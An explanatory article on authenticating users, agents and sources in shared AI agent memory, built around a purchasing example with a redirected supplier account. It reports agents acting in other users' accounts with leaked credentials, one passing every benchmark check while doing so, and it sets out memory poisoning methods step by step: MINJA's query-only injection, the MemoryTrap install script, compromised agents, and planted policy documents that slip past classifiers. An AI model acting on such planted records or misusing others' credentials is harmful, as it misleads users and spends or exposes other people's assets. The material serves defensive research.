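# Authenticating users, agents and data sources in the shared memory of AI agents

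## What shared agent memory is and who can write to it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. The model retains no information between sessions, so developers give many agents a long-term memory, which is a store of text records outside the model. Each record contains text and any data about it, such as an author or a date. When a new task begins, the software copies relevant records into the model's input. A memory is shared when one or more agents read and write it while serving more than one person.

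Early multi-agent systems mostly gave each agent its own memory and let the agents send one another messages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that this caused duplicated work and heavy communication, and that later designers moved to central stores that every agent could reach. Shared memory has improved agents' performance in tests. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) had five simulated users work with seven agents, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Shared memory raised the pass rate by up to 16 percentage points over agents without memory, while memory private to each user-agent pair raised it by about 4. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared sharing with agents that could draw only on their own user's history. They found smaller gains of 2.4 to 4.1 points in step success on a web-navigation test.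 Sharing helped most where the user's own history contained little relevant information.

In August 2026, Tencent launched a beta of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents share chat history, code and documents. Kerner (2026) points out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that a wrong fact in this shared memory harms the whole team, where before it harmed one person.

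### The path of one record

For example, suppose a company of 40 people runs a purchasing assistant. Alice heads finance and is responsible for what the company pays. Bob picks suppliers and places orders. The assistant relies on two agents that share one memory: a research agent, which reads suppliers' web pages and incoming email, and a payments agent, which pays invoices. The company also keeps an internal supplier registry with each supplier's details, and it can query a bank confirmation service, which checks whether an account belongs to the company that claims it. An email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives a new account number for future invoices. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be trying to divert the supplier's payments.

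The research agent opens the email while it gathers prices for Bob, and the account number enters memory. This first step, the write, can happen in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels:

- Some text instructs the agent to remember something, and the agent stores exactly that.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
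- The session ends or the model's input fills up, and the software has the model summarise the history into memory.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

The first channel is the only one in which the incoming text determines what is recorded. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so the email need not contain anything that looks like a command. A plain statement that the supplier has moved to a new bank may be enough.

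The next step is consolidation, in which a model summarises or merges raw material into the records that last. By then the email, Bob's remarks and a price list may all be in the same input, and as Dash and colleagues note, models cannot reliably tell which sentence came from which source. The summary prompts typically do not ask them to keep trusted and untrusted material apart either. Consolidation can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. "An email gives a new account for this supplier" can thus become "The supplier's account is", followed by the number.

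Two weeks later, Bob asks the assistant to settle an invoice, and the software retrieves relevant records. A common method turns the request and each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the records whose lists are closest to the request's. Wang and colleagues rank entries this way. This method compares only meaning, so a short note about the supplier's account will score well whoever wrote it.

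In the last step, the payments agent receives the note as part of its input and acts on it by sending the money. A payment is a consequential action, one with effects outside the conversation. Such actions are why Microsoft wants companies to govern memory as strictly as any other system that can act.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, write this loop as three functions. Suppose the agent serves user u, who makes request x, and it produces an answer y and actions a. A write function W, which here includes consolidation, then updates the store S. When a later user u′ makes request x′, a read function R selects a part z of the store, and the agent f works from the request and that part:

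S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

z = R(S′, u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

For the account number, W receives Bob as the user, because the research agent was working for Bob when it opened the email. The email's sender is not an input. When the payments agent runs, it has no information about the record's author except what z contains.

### Where the records live

The simplest layout is one pooled store. *GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark, models such pools in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of about 13 principals per pool. A principal is a user, agent, organisation or service that can hold rights or answer for its statements. Information spreads fastest in a pool, whether or not it is useful.

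Developers can attach rules to the records in a pool. In *AIM* (2026), each record is either public or private to its owner, and only the user who created a record may update or delete it. Bob therefore can't overwrite an account number that Alice entered, but he or an agent working for him can still add a second record with a different number, and retrieval may then return either one. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) tags each item with the people present when the agent recorded it, and allows the item into a later conversation only if everyone in that conversation is among those people.

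A second layout gives each user a separate store. According to Liu, the memory products LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta separate records by user, agent, session or namespace (a named compartment of the store). A false account number in Bob's store then affects only the tasks that the assistant does for Bob, though those tasks still spend the company's money. Separation also confines corrections, so if Alice learns that the number is false and tells the assistant, her correction stays in her own store.

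Other layouts fall in between, with private stores from which the system promotes some records to a shared one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) found existing frameworks mostly at the two extremes and recommended role-based access as the middle ground. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues had already built such a system in *Collaborative Memory* (2025), with a private and a shared tier and a separate write policy for each. Every fragment carries an unchangeable note of its user, the agents and resources involved, and the time. Hu and colleagues first refine lessons inside one user's memory, then merge only the accepted edits into the common pool; personal preferences never leave the user's store. Wang and colleagues use four levels, so a record belongs to one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody.

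Promotion should have its own check because it makes one person's note available to everyone. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats promotion as a collective decision about who may turn candidate information into lasting common memory, and on what evidence. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into software. It gives each record a risk score between 0 and 1, then blocks promotion at 0.34 or above and retrieval at 0.48 or above. An agent can therefore use a record of its own that scores between the two thresholds, but the record can't be shared.

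Most of these rules determine who may read a record. Wang and colleagues, for example, require that a record's audience stay within both the group for which it is valid and the group to which it may be disclosed. Liu states that the audience rule protects only confidentiality, because a planted record can still reach everyone in the group where it was planted, including the owner. The rules also assume that the system knows who each participant is. Liu assumes that the messaging channel identifies participants correctly, and *GATEMEM* gives the tested agent a requester whose identity is already established.

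### Who and what can write

Users write to shared memory when they tell the assistant to remember something, and also when the software keeps a summary of what they said. Agents record what they have done and learned. The payments agent, for example, may note that a transfer to a certain account went through. Tool output can also reach memory. When the registry returns a supplier's details, they enter the agent's input, and a later summary may include them.

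Web pages, files and emails have no login or write permission, but their text can enter shared memory through the agents that read them. Lin and colleagues conclude that defenses at the write step should cover any content an agent observes that can influence what it stores. The agent that writes an entry may therefore not be the source of its content. For example, a log can correctly name the research agent as the writer of the new account number without showing who supplied the number.

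*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write with five fields: the writing agent, the content, who may see it, its place in time, and its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it changed. The research agent would be recorded as the writing agent. The email's sender could appear only under provenance, and only if some part of the system had recorded the sender before consolidation. Many systems record only a type of source there, such as "user" or "web".

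Formal write permissions cover only some of the sources that add to shared memory. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces in which people log in through an identity service and hold one of three roles. Owners control everything, stewards may edit, and viewers may ask questions and bring their own data but may not change the base. These roles restrict people with accounts but not sources such as a supplier's web page, whose text arrives under the role of whoever sent an agent to read it.

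### Attackers and honest mistakes

An attacker may be an ordinary user with a valid account and no special rights. Lin and colleagues list an attack called MINJA, in which such a user only asks questions, worded so that the agent itself writes the harmful record. At the purchasing company, the attacker could be any employee who talks to the assistant.

An attacker who can only write outside content has less access. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see or edit the memory, change the agent's instructions or pose as a user, but can place text in pages, documents, emails or tool outputs. The attack succeeds only if the agent writes to memory, the entry says what the attacker wants, and a later task retrieves it. These steps can be far apart in time. Microsoft gives the hypothetical case of an assistant that processes a shared document containing hidden instructions, with no visible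 effect. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory. Dash and colleagues do not study shared stores, where a malicious email could mislead people who never received it.

Xiong and colleagues study a third position, the compromised agent. Their attacker controls one or a few agents that look harmless, and either plants notes during normal tasks or writes them directly to a store those agents can reach. The attacker cannot access other agents' private stores, but once a note has moved to shared memory, an agent that never exchanged a message with the writer can retrieve it. A compromised research agent therefore exposes the payments agent even when no channel connects the two.

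An attacker who logs in with Alice's stolen account passes every identity check and gains her authority over payment details. A defence that works against outside authors, who have no identity in the system to verify, may therefore do nothing against this attacker.

A well-meaning user can also cause harm. Yang and colleagues show this with an agent that answers questions about a clinical database. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the explanation. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong count with no sign of the error. At the company, Bob might ask the assistant to send one deposit to a supplier's escrow account, and the assistant might file that account as the supplier's usual one. Bob is who he says he is and told the truth, but the assistant did not record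 that his statement applied to only one payment.

### Five questions about a record

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) distinguishes several properties of a stored item that people tend to conflate when they call memory "trusted". These include where the item came from, what permits it to influence an action, and whether it serves as evidence or as a commitment to act. For a contested record such as the account number, it helps to ask five questions.

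| Question | For the new account number | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | Alice, Bob, an agent, or the sender of an email? | Authentication of the writer or source |
| Was it altered? | Are these the digits the author gave? | A check on the exact text |
| May they write it? | Does the company let this person change payment details? | A rule about writing |
| May it trigger an action? | May the payments agent send money because of it? | A rule about actions |
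| Is it true? | Does the account belong to the supplier? | Evidence from outside the memory, such as the bank confirmation service |

Authentication means verifying that a party is what it claims to be, or that data came from its claimed source. It answers the first question. It also supports the next three, because checking for changes requires a known author to compare against, and applying a rule about rights requires a name to look up. Authorization is the separate step of deciding what an authenticated party may do.

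A record can be false even if its author is verified and authorized and nobody has altered it. Suppose the email is forged and Alice, believing it, enters the number herself. The record meets all three conditions, but the money goes to a thief. A correct record can also be unauthorized. The research agent may copy the right number from the supplier's real website without having permission to change payment details.

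Lin and colleagues combine the first and third questions into one requirement they call write authorization. Every record must have a known source, and a check must confirm that this source made the write and that the rules in force at that moment allowed it. An approval flag inside the record does not count. They add that using a stored value in an action requires two further checks, one on its factual basis (the fifth question) and one on the permission to act (the fourth).

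### Four basic tools

Systems that verify authorship rely on a small set of techniques from cryptography and computer security.

A digital signature uses two very large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Software uses the private key and a text to compute a short value, the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If even one digit of an account number in the text changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the key's owner read it. When consolidation summarizes a signed email, the summary is a new text that the email's signature does not cover.

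A hash chain makes tampering with a sequence of records detectable, but it does not identify who wrote them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint, so a change to an old record alters every fingerprint after it. A person with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so operators keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

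An access token is data that a login service issues after checking who someone is. It typically names the holder, lists what the holder may do, and expires after a while. A program presents the token with each request, and anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Margalit and colleagues describe a memory service with a similar credential, a key issued to each agent. The service's gateway looks up the agent's identity from the key, attaches it to the request, and removes any identity the agent supplied. Without that last step, the research agent could file a note under another agent's name.

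When a browser opens a secure website, usually only the site proves its identity. In a mutually authenticated connection, both sides do. Each presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted authority that a certain public key belongs to a certain party, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The payments agent and the bank confirmation service could connect this way, and each would know that the answer travelled between the right two parties. But this proof covers only the connection, so once the bank's answer is stored in memory, an agent reading it can't tell it from a sentence that someone typed unless the system stores the verified identity with it or the bank signs the answer itself.

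## What goes wrong when a record's author is missing or wrong

The mix-up over "last year" is an example of what Yang and colleagues call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent wrongly applies one user's honest statement to another user's task. They treat it as a failure of scope (the people, tasks and period for which a record is valid). They measured how often it occurs in agents that run on GPT-4o.

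One of their agents, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital databases by writing code, and keeps past questions and solutions in a pooled memory. The researchers tested it on two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. Another agent worked in a simulated workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, and could see everything users had said to it. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the person who stated them, and paired each with up to three related tasks from other users. All of these tasks succeeded when the convention was absent from memory, so the convention was the likely cause of any changed result.

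The conventions changed the result in 57% of runs on Slack, 60% on MIMIC-III and 71% on eICU. An office would probably meet the problem less often than that, because the researchers chose tasks that an earlier convention was likely to affect. They distinguish three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination changes what a term means. One user wanted microbiology cultures counted as lab tests for a dashboard. A later user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and got a list that included cultures.
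- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes data. One user wanted costs rounded to whole numbers, and a later user who needed exact figures got rounded ones.
- Procedural contamination changes how the agent goes about a task. On Slack, one user agreed that the agent should skip messages with links when it counted activity, since such messages are usually automated. A later user wanted every message counted and got a wrong ranking.

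On eICU, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, the altered code often broke, and 41% of failures produced no answer. A user will notice a missing answer but has little reason to doubt a plausible number.

Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each interaction before storage, keeping the request, the facts and the useful steps but removing personal preferences and local conventions. If the model couldn't separate what to keep from what to remove, the system stored nothing. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. The hospital agent's records included program code, and the rewriting removed a convention's description but left the code that applied it. For example, an instruction to round costs would disappear, but the stored program would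 still round them. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program. On eICU they still changed half of the results, down from 64%.

Rewriting also removes the convention for the person who wanted it. Yang and colleagues suggest attaching the user, the task and the scope to each record instead, though they did not test this. Many systems would first have to stop discarding the information this requires. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, tested memory on simulated group conversations, using questions whose answers depend on who is asking. They concluded that current systems erase features of a conversation's structure and vocabulary when writing memories, and that group memory depends on those features.

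### Another user's password

When an agent misapplies a password, it can act in someone else's account rather than just give a wrong answer, as it would with a misapplied convention. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Whose Credential Is It?* using AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 users have accounts with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. They pooled all 763 distinct credentials (each a username and password for one app) from the users' histories in one store, with one credential per record.

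For each of 414 tasks, the researchers checked the five records the system retrieved. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those records included another user's credential for that app. Across 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of records, this share ranged from 29% to almost 100%. Only a separate store for each user reduced it to zero.

However, agents rarely used these credentials. When the notes described earlier sessions, DeepSeek Flash never acted in another user's account in 60 tasks. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it did so in 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. When a language model had written the notes, neither model misused the credentials in 60 tasks, although the input for 57 of them contained another user's password.

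Misuse became common when memory lacked the user's own credential for the app and supplied a single credential from someone else, worded as the user's own. DeepSeek entered the wrong account in 34 to 36 of 60 runs when given only the top-ranked note, reworded in this way, and in 8 when given five such notes. Several conflicting candidates apparently led the model to look up the right password instead.

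### The confused deputy

So and colleagues call an agent that makes this mistake a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights to do something for a person who lacks those rights. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory, which also held the billing file. When a customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the output file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

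*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) puts this formally. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) the right to perform operation r on object o. A confused deputy occurs when U sends D a request, D exercises the right as a consequence, and

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), while (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).

Priv is the set of rights a party holds. The definition applies even when D knows exactly who U is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who logs in correctly and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database, but the employee doesn't. Verifying the login won't prevent the leak unless the agent also limits itself to the employee's rights.

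The customer in Hardy's example named the billing file, but in a shared memory, retrieval may supply Alice's password even when Bob has asked only for something ordinary in his own account.

### From exposure to harm

To find out where such mistakes can be stopped, So and colleagues divide harm into three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's credential reaches the agent's input. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts with that user's login. State change (S) means that the other user's account differs at the end of the run. The probability of harm is then a product:

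Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

The equation assumes that an agent can enter another account only with a credential in its input, and that the other account changes only through its own login. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld, where no agent entered another user's account in 500 runs without memory. The second fails in an app where people can edit one another's files, so the product covers only part of the harm there. The product also leaves out harm from reading, because an agent that opens Alice's mailbox for Bob violates her privacy without changing her account.

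Separate stores make an agent less likely to be exposed to another user's records. The wording of a record affects whether an exposed agent uses it, and the researchers measured this with a stress test. They gave each agent a memory of the requester's own logins and replaced one of them with another user's valid login. When the record named no owner and was worded as the requester's own, seven models each used the login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. DeepSeek used the login in 31 runs and changed the account in 10. Every run included the other user's login, so DeepSeek's probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29%.

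That 29% isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents do this, because the researchers put the foreign credential into every run and removed the user's own, and in practice either condition may be absent. When they put the user's own credential back beside the foreign one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. In a customer-service benchmark where the agent must authenticate customers before acting, retrieval exposed another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but agents accessed other customers' data no more often than they did without memory.

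Ordinary success tests can miss when an agent uses the wrong person's account. In one run, DeepSeek had to buy earbuds for a user named Andrew. It logged in as another person, Katie, ordered them with her saved card, had them sent to her address, and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks. Across three models, 29 runs passed the official check while using another person's login.

### What the owner's name changes

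The record in the earbuds run did include Katie's name, in a tag at the end of the line, but So and colleagues found that the form of the name matters. They compared two versions of a note about an earlier login that differed only in whether the sentence named the person the session was for. Across 305 pairs of runs, each with the same model, task and credential, naming the person reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. The improvement came from four of the seven models, because the other three showed little misuse with either version.

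When usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused the unnamed notes in 17 of 35 runs and the named ones in none, so the agents weren't simply comparing a name with an email address. A tag at the end of the line was less reliable than a name in the sentence. It cut misuse from 28 of 35 runs to 0 for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet. A general instruction to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the requester also helped less than a name in the sentence, and Sonnet still misused unlabelled records in 25 runs.

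When memory contained only the requester's own, correct logins, written as named notes, the three models tested completed 3 to 5 fewer of 35 tasks than they did without memory. They also looked up passwords that were already in memory more often than they did with plain records. Notes in the same sentence form but without names led to about as many look-ups, so the sentence form probably caused the extra look-ups. A record that began with an owner field kept look-ups low and still reduced misuse, to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet.

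A false name removed most of the protection. When the researchers labelled the foreign credential with the requester's name, the two models used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs if the label was a sentence, and in 32 and 30 if it was an owner field, which is about as often as with no owner named. An agent cannot tell from the label whether the named owner is correct.

Software can't reliably restore a missing owner later, either. A model given the list of users identified the owner of 69% of the unnamed notes, but it failed on every note whose owner had a phone number as a username. The owner is easiest to record when the agent writes the note, because the system can then identify the user the agent is serving. The paper by So and colleagues recommends taking the owner from an authenticated session at that point, and also keeping separate stores.

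### Correct labels and wrong use

A password belongs to one account holder, so an agent that knows the owner's name knows who may use it. Agents have more difficulty keeping different users' preferences apart. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their system in which an agent could retrieve other users' preferences as well as its own user's, each labeled with the name of its source. They instructed the agent to give priority to the current user's preferences and treat the others as weak hints. In one benchmark, of delivery, shopping and travel tasks, they also forbade it to copy another user's exact values into final actions. In the other, of programming tasks, they instructed it not to let another user's rules override the current user's.

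Agents sometimes used other users' preferences anyway. Hu and colleagues examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen such preferences, and counted a case only if the output contained a value from one of them and this directly caused the failure. They confirmed 235 cases among 6,809 failures in the service tasks and 166 among 4,904 in the programming tasks, about 3.4% of each. The rate ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek to 10.7% for Gemma in programming. These are shares of failures, so the share of all tasks that went wrong in this way is smaller. The count also relies on the verdicts of a single model, which judged each case three times. A case counted only if all three verdicts agreed, and requiring only two would raise the programming figure to 5.5%.

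The test system reserved seven of the ten retrieval places for the current user's preferences. Without the reservation, fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences belonged to that user, and performance fell. Hu and colleagues' final design therefore gives the agent no access to other users' preferences and shares only general procedures. On the service tasks, its average success rate was 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points higher than the labelled version's, depending on the model.

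### An ordinary user as the attacker

MINJA, an attack presented by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, targets agents that save each question with their reasoning and use similar past cases as examples. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a plausible claim that the data have moved. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks further questions with less and less of the claim attached. The agent keeps making the false connection because it retrieves its earlier records as examples, and the last record pairs a harmless question with false reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

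Dong and colleagues tested a hospital agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target triggered the false reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% for patient records in MIMIC-III to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It measures how often the false reasoning appeared, not how often a harmful action followed. The attack assumes that users share one memory, though Dong and colleagues point out an attacker could get past separate stores by taking over someone's account.

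Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealized, because a hospital's memory would already contain many legitimate records. When they ran the attack on a hospital agent with an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with the small model Llama 3.1. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates dropped to 6.67% and 0%. The rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three.

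The objection is sound, but the test behind it is small. It used one pair of patients and two to four malicious queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 for each target. It also ranked records by how many characters differed from the question, which favoured legitimate records about the same patient. Dong and colleagues had already varied the number of harmless queries, with mixed results. As it rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III but stayed near 98% for the shopping agent. Existing records seem to protect a subject when many of them resemble the victim's question. At the purchasing company, a new supplier with no history would lack this protection.

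Sunil and colleagues also tried to stop the attack by scoring each record for trustworthiness before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records that reached it, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every one a perfect score. The filter examined the text and the code but did not check whether the user had any authority to say that a patient's data had moved.

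### A script with the user's rights

MINJA works through conversation, but Cisco researchers found another route, through a developer's computer. One of them calls the attack MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that issues guidance on software security. The target was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept notes in memory files and loaded their first 200 lines into its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model.

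According to Cisco, the attack began when a developer asked the agent to set up a code project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the developer approved. The installation ran a hidden script that overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed a settings file to add the attacker's text to every later prompt. The changes survived restarts. When the researchers then asked the agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

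Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives memory files less authority but does not establish who wrote them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and, by design, lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories, a policy that treated the malicious script as if it were the developer.

Cisco demonstrated the attack on a single developer's memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler warned that when agents share context, one poisoned item could reach other users and background helper agents. Habler also described "trust laundering", in which untrusted material mixes with trusted material until nobody can tell them apart.

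### Which failures a verified author would have prevented

| Failure | Would a verified author have prevented it? | Rule about scope that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses another user's unlabelled password | In nearly all test runs, if the owner's name was in the sentence | Only the owner's tasks may use it |
| Password carries the wrong owner's name | Yes, if the system verifies the owner when it stores the record | Only the owner's tasks may use it |
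| One user's convention alters another's result | No, the author was genuine | It applies to one user, task or period |
| Agent follows another user's labelled preference | No, the label was already correct | Only its author's tasks may retrieve it |
| User plants false reasoning (MINJA) | No, the attacker had a valid account | Users may not redefine other people's data |
| Script rewrites memory (MemoryTrap) | Only if the check can tell the script from the user | Installation scripts may not write memory |

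A system can authenticate a user correctly and still record the wrong owner for a password. Suppose Alice types her password into a conversation that Bob started. The login session identifies Bob, and if the system copies his name into the owner field, the record is wrong. The system would need to check whose account the password belongs to as well as who opened the session.

Knowing who stated a convention isn't enough to determine where it applies. If the record shows that Bob defined "last year" as the past 12 months, an agent still can't tell whether this is his habit, a rule for one report or company policy. Knowing the kind of information isn't enough to determine its scope either. When Wang and colleagues tested whether private facts leaked between users, they took the privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same category could be private for one person and not for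 another. The agent would have to ask, or the system would have to start with a narrow scope and let someone with authority widen it.

Verified authorship would still help against MINJA. If each record identifies both the agent that wrote it and the user whose request led to it, the hospital can limit the record's use to that user's tasks. Once the hospital discovers one of the attacker's records, it can also find the others.

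Whether authentication would have caught the forgery in MemoryTrap depends on what the system accepts as proof of authorship. Checking which account made the change would not have caught it, because the script ran under the developer's account. A digital signature on each memory entry could have exposed the forgery, but only if the script could neither read the developer's private key nor get other software on the machine to sign for it.

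## What source-type labels stop and what they miss

Many memory systems label records by type of source, such as "user", "tool" or "web", but these labels don't identify the specific user, tool or website. A label has no effect until a rule uses it. The rule can prohibit an action outright, such as letting a web record trigger a payment, or it can count the label toward a score along with other evidence.

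### How a label becomes a decision

The MAPLE-Guard risk score, from Xiong and colleagues, is a weighted sum of eight signals, each between 0 and 1. A provenance signal (weight 0.24) rates the type of source, and a lineage signal (0.20) rates the route the record took between agents and stores. Four more signals (0.50 combined) check the text for suspicious wording, such as claims to be "verified" or instructions to reuse the record. Another (0.04) rises when most retrieved records give the same answer. The last signal (only 0.02) depends on how far the system trusts the particular agent that wrote the record.

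Suppose the research agent stores the supplier's new account number and the software labels the record as an external observation. The provenance signal adds 0.45 for an outside source and 0.40 for content marked external, which makes 0.85. The lineage signal adds 0.18 for each of seven markers it finds in the record's history, and here it finds one. If the text contains nothing suspicious and the research agent has the default trust of 0.5, the risk score is

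r = 0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

MAPLE-Guard checks a record at four gates: when an agent writes it, retrieves it or asks to promote it to shared memory, and when another agent is about to reuse it. A score of 0.25 would not stop a record at any of them, because it is below the cutoffs at the first three (0.50, 0.48 and 0.34) and the fourth has no cutoff. But the gates also apply rules that ignore the score. The promotion gate refuses any record marked external, so the account number stays in the research agent's private memory and the payments agent never receives it. If the email had called the number "verified", the write gate would have quarantined the record, because such a claim from an outside source is enough to trigger quarantine.

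Now suppose only the label changes, and the software files the same text and number as something Bob said. Both source signals fall to 0, the score drops to 0.01, and nothing about the record's source would now make the promotion gate refuse it.

Xiong and colleagues tested the gates on tasks from AppWorld in which attackers had planted false experiences in memory. Agents using a Gemma model met the benchmark's standard for correct output on 65.0% of tasks when records were filtered only at retrieval, and on 88.4% with all four gates. The share of honest agents' outputs that had drawn on a poisoned record and failed the task fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. Both versions used the same labels and scoring, so the comparison measures the benefit of checking at more points and doesn't test the labels themselves. In a separate comparison on AppWorld, agents succeeded on 24.1% of tasks with no defence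 and 95.3% with the full guard.

The guard also relied on feedback that few companies could provide. After each task, it adjusted its trust in the records the agents had used, based on whether the task had succeeded according to the benchmark's answer key. Without that feedback, the 88.4% fell to 67.7%. Results also varied between attacks. In a test with malicious tool output, 56.1% of honest agents' outputs still failed after drawing on poisoned records, while PIGuard, a detector that examines only the text, reduced this to 32.3%.

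Xiong and colleagues state that the guard assumes trustworthy metadata. They did not test an attacker who forges a record's source, writer, scope or history.

### Labels inferred from the text

A system that did not record the source of information on arrival may try to infer it later from the wording. At the purchasing company, memory might contain the note "Alice confirmed the supplier's new account". This could just as well have come from the email, whose author could write anything about Alice, but a model reading the note would probably conclude that the information came from Alice.

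Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested such a check on 726 scenarios built from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In the 629 attack scenarios, the agent stored outside material during one task and relied on it for a risky action in a later one. The other 97 were legitimate tasks that a user had confirmed.

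When the check accepted records that read like the user's own history, the attacker's intended action took place in 98.4% of runs. A stricter version, which accepted only records that read like confirmations, stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate task. Neither version was usable, because summaries of attacks looked like summaries of genuine history.

### One label for many people

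A system can avoid guessing the label by setting it from the channel the content arrived through. Everything typed into the chat window becomes "user", and everything from the inbox becomes "external". These labels can be correct but too coarse. All 40 employees of the purchasing company use the same chat window, so "user" covers both Alice, who may change payment details, and Bob, who may not. If the system accepts changes to payment details from any record labeled "user", any employee can redirect the company's money. If it rejects them, Alice can't do that part of her job through the assistant.

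*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) sorts sources into four types: user, trusted tool, agent and untrusted external. Records from the user or a trusted tool may trigger actions. An agent's notes may inform the agent but not trigger actions, and untrusted records may do neither without further support. Louck designed this scheme for an agent with one user and counts messages from other users as untrusted external content.

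In a shared memory, when the assistant works for Bob, this classification gives Alice's genuine correction to an account number the same standing as a sentence from a web page. The company could label all employees "user", but then Bob's passing remark would have the same authority as Alice's decision. The company's actual rule depends on who works in finance, which none of the four types can express.

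Uploaded documents raise the same problem. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of three agents that wrote financial or medical reports from one shared document store. The rules for these reports prohibited certain identifiers, such as customer numbers. The attacker could only upload a single document through the normal route. That document read like an ordinary compliance policy and led agents to include the prohibited identifier. The store had no source labels, so the planted policy had the same standing as the 90 genuine documents.

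Of 70 planted documents, 65 changed the agents' output and also passed two specialised safety classifiers at every check, including one trained on memory poisoning. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier. The agents treated the documents as company policy. The effect appeared in all five models tested, and in longer tests it reached full strength within five sessions and lasted through the twentieth.

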